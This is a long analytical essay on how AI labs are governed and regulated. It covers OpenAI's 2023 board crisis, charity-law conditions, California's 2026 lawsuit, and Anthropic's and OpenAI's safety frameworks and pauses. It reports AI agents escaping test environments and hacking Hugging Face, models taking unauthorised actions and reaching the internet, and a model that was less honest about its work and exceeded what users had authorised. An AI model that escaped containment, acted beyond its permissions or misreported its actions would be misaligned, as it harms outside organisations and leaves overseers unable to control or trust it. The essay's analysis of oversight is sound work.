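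The Act may not cover these accidents, because it exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Benifei and three other members of Parliament say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported both positions. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But a court would have to decide how far the exemption reaches, and the lawmakers' reading should still be taken seriously because one of them negotiated the text.

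American law can also obstruct the AI Office, because a European right to examine a model is hard to use while the US government forbids the developer to share it. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export controls of June 2026, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

By 4 December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents, and its spokesperson said it had only requested information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both in December or January. People familiar with the plans said the escapes might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the first major case would centre on the disputed exemption.

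## How did regulators respond to the OpenAI crisis, and what could existing law reach?

Most of the senators who led on AI declined to comment during the week of OpenAI's crisis. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, told Axios that he saw more need than ever for Congress to set "some rules of the road" for AI's risks. But a Democratic staff member told Axios that Altman's departure would not change their work, because they wrote policy about products and "not the shake-up of the leadership". That approach suits AI labs less well than many other industries, because in 2023 a lab's leaders decided how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it.

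Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted OpenAI to publish the findings of any investigation into the dismissal. OpenAI eventually published a short summary of WilmerHale's review.

Congress passed no new law, so regulators had to use existing laws. These let them ask whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI, whether OpenAI had misled its customers or investors, and whether it still served its charitable purpose. Only the last question had much to do with whether the board could do its job.

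### Competition law

Competition authorities review mergers, and in some countries they can also review a deal that gives one company influence over another without a purchase. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff raised the possibility of such a review. Steve Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that Microsoft's cloud credits and its rights to OpenAI's technology already amounted to "acquisition by another name". California law made it easier for staff to move to Microsoft en masse, because employers there cannot enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

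Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry on 8 December 2023, citing recent changes in OpenAI's governance, some of which involved Microsoft. Under British law, a move from "material influence" over a company's policy to actual control of it can count as a merger, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had made that move. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gained control, so the CMA had no power to take the merger inquiry further.

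The European Commission said in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. By June it had decided it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but it continued to ask about exclusive terms in the partnership.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a broader approach, ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic in January 2024 to supply information about their partnerships. It asked about investors' rights to oversee the labs, so it collected some evidence about governance. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that such deals could tie AI developers to one cloud company and give investors sensitive information about them, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

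Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while authorities were still examining the partnership, and said the new board had made good progress. The scrutiny may have encouraged Microsoft to leave. But competition authorities are concerned with a board too weak to dismiss its chief executive only if another company has gained the power the board lost.

### Consumer law

The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Four months before the crisis, it opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people by generating false statements about them. No charges are known to have followed.

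On 21 November 2023, the day OpenAI's directors agreed to reinstate Sam Altman, the FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to make it easier for staff to demand documents and testimony in investigations of AI products generally. The resolution lasts ten years, and there is no sign the crisis prompted it.

Consumer law can reach decisions inside a lab if the lab has made public promises about them. The FTC used it this way in October 2026, when it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's conduct. States have similar powers, and in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. The subjects included advertising, health data, children, company policies and the tendency of models to flatter their users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US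 state attorneys general*). They did not include the state of the board, and a company can be truthful with its customers even if its board cannot control its chief executive.

### Securities and criminal law

The board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" raised the possibility that he had also misled the investors who bought shares in OpenAI's profits. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating this possibility, had sent a subpoena in December and was examining Altman's internal communications. The newspaper had earlier reported that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were asking about his alleged lack of candour. Neither office is known to have brought charges.

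Securities law protects investors, and many of OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back. A chief executive who hid a safety problem from his directors would have broken securities law only if he had also deceived investors about something that mattered to their investment. Criminal law was narrower still, because prosecutors would have had to prove a crime such as fraud.

The SEC will have more to examine if OpenAI sells shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look at Altman's business dealings before any sale. Listed companies must disclose a good deal about their directors and conflicts of interest, so investors would learn more about OpenAI's governance. The SEC would still be concerned with whether the company had described that governance honestly.

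### Why California and Delaware could question the board

Unlike a business, a charity has no owners who can sue its directors, and the people it is meant to help are usually too numerous or too vague a group to go to court. American states therefore make their attorneys general responsible for protecting a charity's purpose and assets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

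Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in his state. Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025) cites a state law that gives him "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

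The attorneys general could therefore ask whether the directors were loyal to the charity's mission and had enough control over the business to pursue it. Neither stepped in publicly during the five-day crisis in November 2023. Their opportunity to intervene came later, when OpenAI wanted to change its structure.

Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Bonta's office also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. That month it also told Bonta that it "is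 and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

The review gave the two officials influence over matters well beyond share ownership because, unlike other attorneys general, they could threaten to oppose a deal worth billions of dollars. In September 2025, after reports linking chatbots to suicides, they met OpenAI and wrote to its board. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that they reminded the directors that the restructuring was subject to review and urged them to do more about safety.

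### The conditions of October 2025

In late October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Both states attached mostly the same conditions. Bonta's memorandum mostly covers four subjects.

When the company's directors deal with safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This is unusually strict for a business, but weaker than OpenAI's old structure, which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, regretted that the rule does not expressly cover matters such as lobbying. The group's members include a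 former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two AI safety organisations. The memorandum also leaves "safety and security issues" largely undefined, so the company could treat the timing of a release as a commercial question. Even under the rule, a director who sincerely believed that a fast release would benefit humanity could vote for it.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. He told Fortune (2026) that this would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The conditions partly address this concern by giving safety decisions special treatment and requiring OpenAI to keep publishing its charter, which commits it to long-term safety. Delaware's announcement also describes the mission as including safe development. But a court would have an easier task if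 the mission explicitly mentioned safety.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The memorandum keeps the committee within the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee can stop a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see the information directors receive. The full extent of the committee's authority depends on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

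The nonprofit appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, but this power is weaker than it seems because the two boards had almost the same members, and directors are unlikely to remove themselves. Bonta required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent of management and have no interest that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides who meets that test.

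OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at OpenAI's expense. The memorandum does not let him veto the proposal, but he has three weeks to go to court before it takes effect.

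The agreement also requires members of the nonprofit's board to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff to be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's 2023 promises to the White House had no such legal backing.

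The conditions would have made only a modest difference had they been in force in November 2023. California's list of events that require notice does not include dismissing a chief executive, although Delaware's announcement refers more broadly to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The attorneys general could have asked for explanations sooner, but they could not have stopped employees from threatening to leave for Microsoft.

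One less prominent condition might help a future board more. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about how much that is. If the board asks, it is legally entitled to more help than the directors had in 2023, when few people worked for them who did not also work for Altman.

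Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI once someone develops it. It also gained a reason to hurry, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. But the group thought the states might supervise OpenAI more actively, since they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

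### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's record on each commitment in the agreement. The table gives its verdicts on the most important ones.

| Commitment | Verdict in September 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Possibly broken | Safety incidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Kept | The committee had formally asked for two delays |
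| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Possibly broken | No known staff for overseeing the company |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Undecided | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| Most company directors are independent | Possibly broken | Many directors had business ties to OpenAI or its industry |
| The company publishes an annual report | Undecided | The first was not yet due |
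| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general | Presumably kept | Nothing about the meetings was public |
| The state gets 21 days' notice | Presumably kept | No known event had required it |

Several of these verdicts are guesses, because OpenAI has published little about how the arrangement works. The evidence on the safety committee is better. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. His account is the strongest sign that the committee has some real power, and even these critics accept it. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and nobody has said which models it delayed or why.

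The nonprofit has been more visible as a donor than as a supervisor. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said that the nonprofit expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and announced new heads for its work on health and on societal resilience to AI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A charity can oversee a laboratory without having one of its own, but it needs people who can tell whether the laboratory is doing its work properly. A committee of part-time directors can hardly follow a company with thousands of employees by itself.

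On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano led research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI until 2021, founded a nonprofit research group and then worked on testing models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. He kept his government post, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluations of any company's models.

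The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen it. *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum", suspected it was a public relations move after the summer's bad news, and pointed out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The criticism of the overlap is fair. The complaint about timing is weaker, because OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before its deadline and chose someone with the technical knowledge that critics had been asking for.

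Conflicts of interest may be harder to fix. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that are significant customers of OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian unions, charities and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted him to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of the Cerebras contract. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so if it did leave any out, he might be able to reopen the deal.

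### California's lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the kind of event the safety conditions were meant to prevent. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), who had no special authority over OpenAI, wrote to Altman in August that the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe was an imminent danger. Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI.

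On 16 November the California Attorney General sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, overlooked or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

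According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as ‘Public Nuisance’ Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab had found, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and open effort to deal with it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

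Bonta based the case on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. He did not use charity law, although he had long negotiated conditions under it. To win under charity law, he would probably have had to show what OpenAI's directors knew and how they made their decisions, and he says the company has refused to give him detailed information. Under the laws he chose, he can concentrate on what the company did and what it told the public.

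The complaint asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction is the greater threat to the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. If he wins, a court could set rules for how a frontier lab tests its models, which Congress has never done.

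### Labs that were never charities

Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI have never been charities, so no attorney general is responsible for protecting their assets on humanity's behalf. If one of them reorganised its board or dropped a safety committee, California and Delaware could not use charity law to demand conditions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, but attorneys general are not the main regulators of such companies. Not For Private Gain notes that under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose.

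Even at OpenAI, the states' powers depend on the nonprofit. Several of the memorandum's protections last only while the nonprofit holds its special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. If it did, the attorneys general would still have a duty to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets, but they would have much less influence over the company that builds the models.

Bonta's lawsuit relies on laws that apply to any business, so a victory could affect other labs. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A lab facing such a suit might promise better oversight in a settlement. But an attorney general would first need evidence of deception or public harm, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate over its board and safety committee because its founders had set it up as a charity in 2015.

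## Why was governance inside the labs judged insufficient?

In late 2023, a frontier lab's board, managers and staff made most of the decisions about the safety of its models. Critics argued that these people could not restrain the lab once caution became expensive, and their main example was the OpenAI crisis.

Eleven days after Altman's dismissal, a Lawfare editor and two law professors published the fullest early version of the argument that governance inside the labs was insufficient, *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023). They called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera", arguing that a company that wants both safety and sales must keep choosing between them and cannot credibly commit to moving slowly. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary frameworks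 for decades although software makers had little financial reason to delay a product to make it secure.

The three wrote when the directors' motives were still unclear, and they assumed that the board had mainly wanted more caution. Later testimony suggested that the directors had instead been concerned about Altman's candour. This weakens the account of a conflict between safety and commerce, but staff and Microsoft were able to reverse the board's decision whatever its motive.

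Six months later, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman made a similar argument. Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Business Insider quoted their view that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff boded ill for OpenAI's experiment. They knew the company from the inside, but they also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it puts less of the blame for the failed dismissal on the directors.

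### Profit, information and competition

The claim that profit and equity discourage caution has some support, because OpenAI's employees stood to make a lot of money from a share sale when they threatened to leave. Lostri and colleagues also expected that, over time, researchers would choose secure jobs at companies that ship products over jobs at a company whose board might destroy it, and that investors might do the same.

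Even employees with money at stake can evidently favour caution. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. Their companies' equity was worth more than ever, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share listings, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But the mechanism could slow every lab, which would threaten the value of their shares much less than a slowdown at their own company alone.

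Another claim is that managers control what the board knows. Directors work part-time and learn about most safety problems from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Toner's complaints about Altman were largely about this, but the problem can arise under an honest chief executive too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve a report on the company's risks before the board receives it. Anthropic tries to compensate by giving most staff the unredacted report, letting them complain anonymously about breaches, and updating the board on those complaints every quarter. Anthropic's directors are therefore more likely to hear bad news than OpenAI's were in 2023, although the company still handles the complaints.

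A lab that slows down may fall behind its competitors. Lostri and colleagues mentioned reports that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because it feared Anthropic was building a chatbot. The labs now make this argument themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The labs have an interest in saying this because it excuses their own speed, but accepting it means accepting much of the case against self-governance.

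The most durable objection is that a lab's decisions can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had made the general point in November 2023 in GZERO's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*. She said that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public research and scrutiny, and that companies alone could not legitimately do this. Her objection would apply even to a lab with an honest chief executive and a well-informed board, because the lab would still be choosing risks for people who could not vote it out.

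### How much can one failed board prove?

Toner and McCauley argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. Social scientists call this a most-likely case. If something fails where conditions favour it, it will probably fail elsewhere. OpenAI had unusual advantages, including control by a charity and investors without a vote, but it also had unusual handicaps, above all its dependence on Microsoft and a board that would not explain itself.

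The crisis therefore shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not always enough to control a lab. It does not show that internal governance will fail at every lab. Whether the lesson applies elsewhere depends on whether the same causes are present. Other labs also need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of capital, but another board could explain its reasons and prepare a successor.

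Some commentators thought better governance was the answer. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity* criticised the "desperate amateurishness" of the changes of chief executive. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argued that the crisis showed the need for a more legitimate form of corporate governance, and expressed little confidence in the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation". Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reported the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". OpenAI had limited its investors' formal rights but had done little to limit Altman's influence over the staff.

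### The case for self-governance

The labs know their models best and can act quickly. Immediately after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about a month later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates how slowly political institutions move by comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But a company can act quickly only on problems it notices, and California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

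A second defence is that nobody yet knows what good rules would be. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He compared the labs' safety policies to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He wrote that critics should worry less about weak justifications and look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a reasonable way to learn about safeguards, but it makes it hard to tell whether a revision weakens a policy or improves it. Karnofsky later led Anthropic's largest revision of its safety policy.

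Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted a more modest defence of voluntary commitments, that they let officials see prototypes of future policies. This has happened in California, New York and the EU, which now expect large developers to have safety frameworks much like the ones the labs invented. But if legislators copy documents written by the largest labs, the law may suit those labs better than their smaller competitors. Andrew Ng similarly feared that licensing would protect incumbents.

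Anthropic also has a strategic argument, quoted in Lawfare, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier". This may be true, but it gives Anthropic a safety reason to keep up with its competitors whenever caution would make it fall behind.

Few people in 2023 defended self-governance as a permanent arrangement. Ng and Mistral's Arthur Mensch objected to regulating models, which is different from trusting the labs' boards. The White House presented its voluntary commitments as a stopgap. Some positions have almost reversed since then. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and in November Amodei asked for laws that could block dangerous training. The Trump administration relies on a voluntary accord, and Rishi Sunak now opposes regulation.

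### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A lab also writes and interprets its own promises, and can rewrite them. The safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 are the best test of how much this matters.

Anthropic's policy came first, in September. If a model reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. If its models outgrew its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

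Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could at first loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

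Other changes that year support Karnofsky's case for learning by trial. Anthropic had treated a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to apply ASL-3, but later decided that this level of ability did not justify the standard. It had also required a full assessment every three months, and found that teams were putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. A legislature that had copied either rule into law in 2023 would soon have needed to amend that law.

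The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that it applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared.

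On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, for example, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also blamed uncertain tests, slow governments and safeguards that no company could build alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

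Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. For now, it counts a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The promise does not apply when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when an outsider would most want a delay.

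Anthropic replaced the old promise with a published list of non-binding safety goals and a public report, every three to six months, on the risks of its models. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and still think the company will be "grading its own homework", but they came to prefer it to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

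Their defence of Anthropic's honesty is fair, but they concede the central point of the Lawfare essay. Even sympathetic experts did not find the best-known promise to slow down credible, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to choose between keeping it and protecting its competitive position. Anthropic's board approved the change, which required no outside approval. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions.

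### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, a month after the board crisis, though it had announced in October that it was working on such a policy. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. Managers made these decisions, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of models above a certain capability. Microsoft could use this board to check OpenAI's release decisions, but it also wanted to sell the models.

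In April 2025 OpenAI cut the levels to two, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary rules for using its products. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change and judged that the overall danger would not meaningfully increase. Both labs' frameworks now had an exception based on competitors' actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of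 preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rewriting a rule just as it begins to constrain the company deserves suspicion, but OpenAI also tightened its practice. It added monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the nonprofit's safety committee "may" oversee these decisions.

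### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most systematic study of compliance covers the White House commitments of July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed about their behaviour. In the first version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent, which rose to 54 per cent in the later version. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent.

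A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it did not publish what it had done. The difference matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. The score of 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the models were badly protected, but much better evidence that the public could not check. A high score does not guarantee safety either, as OpenAI came first in the study and its agents broke into Hugging Face about a year later.

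The Cambridge review of October 2023 graded companies on their written policies, and Anthropic's top score included credit for its policy on when to slow down or pause. Such a score can become outdated as soon as the company revises the policy.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the system of voluntary commitments instead of the companies. He compared it with five other arrangements, including US medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act, on six criteria from political theory. The labs' commitments failed four: legitimacy, accountability, resilience, and the ability of affected people to challenge decisions. No other arrangement failed more than one. Rost credits the labs with investing more in safety than any law required, and says another analyst might reach different ratings. He overstates his case when he writes that nobody could impose consequences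 on a lab, since OpenAI had accepted legally enforceable conditions from California six months earlier.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Soon after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, both labs began to pause anyway.

| Announced in 2026 | Lab | What it paused or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability |
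| 1 September | Anthropic | Some hacking tests, and several weeks of higher-risk training | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | An agent in training reached a public chatbot |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled | Poor results in its own alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model, from November to January | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

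OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a written threshold can influence a lab. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing when a model became Critical, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. But the hack had happened only weeks earlier and might have led to a pause without any framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The pause affected only part of the company's work, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the end of September.

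Anthropic paused some of its AI training although it had made no promise that required it to. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic did not think it needed to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) then revealed that the company had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents, probably starting before it made that statement. The pause counts in Anthropic's favour, but outsiders could not have known about it until the company chose to tell them.

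The September pause shows how quickly a lab can govern itself, but also the limits of self-governance. OpenAI halted its most advanced training when an agent found a way onto the internet only weeks after the company had tightened its controls. It had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging. Other agents that OpenAI set to attack those connections found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a precaution that no law specifically required and that it might have taken before the first hack.

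GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for defenders of the labs, because OpenAI's own tests found before release that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* praised the decision not to release it, but pointed out that OpenAI could easily skip a version because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Altman treated it as a normal product decision, since users would not have liked the model. Caution was therefore also in OpenAI's commercial interest, so the case cannot show what the company would do if the two conflicted.

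Anthropic's delay in November came closer to such a conflict, because no accident preceded it and the company had gone public only eleven days earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that markets punish caution, although one day's trading proves little.

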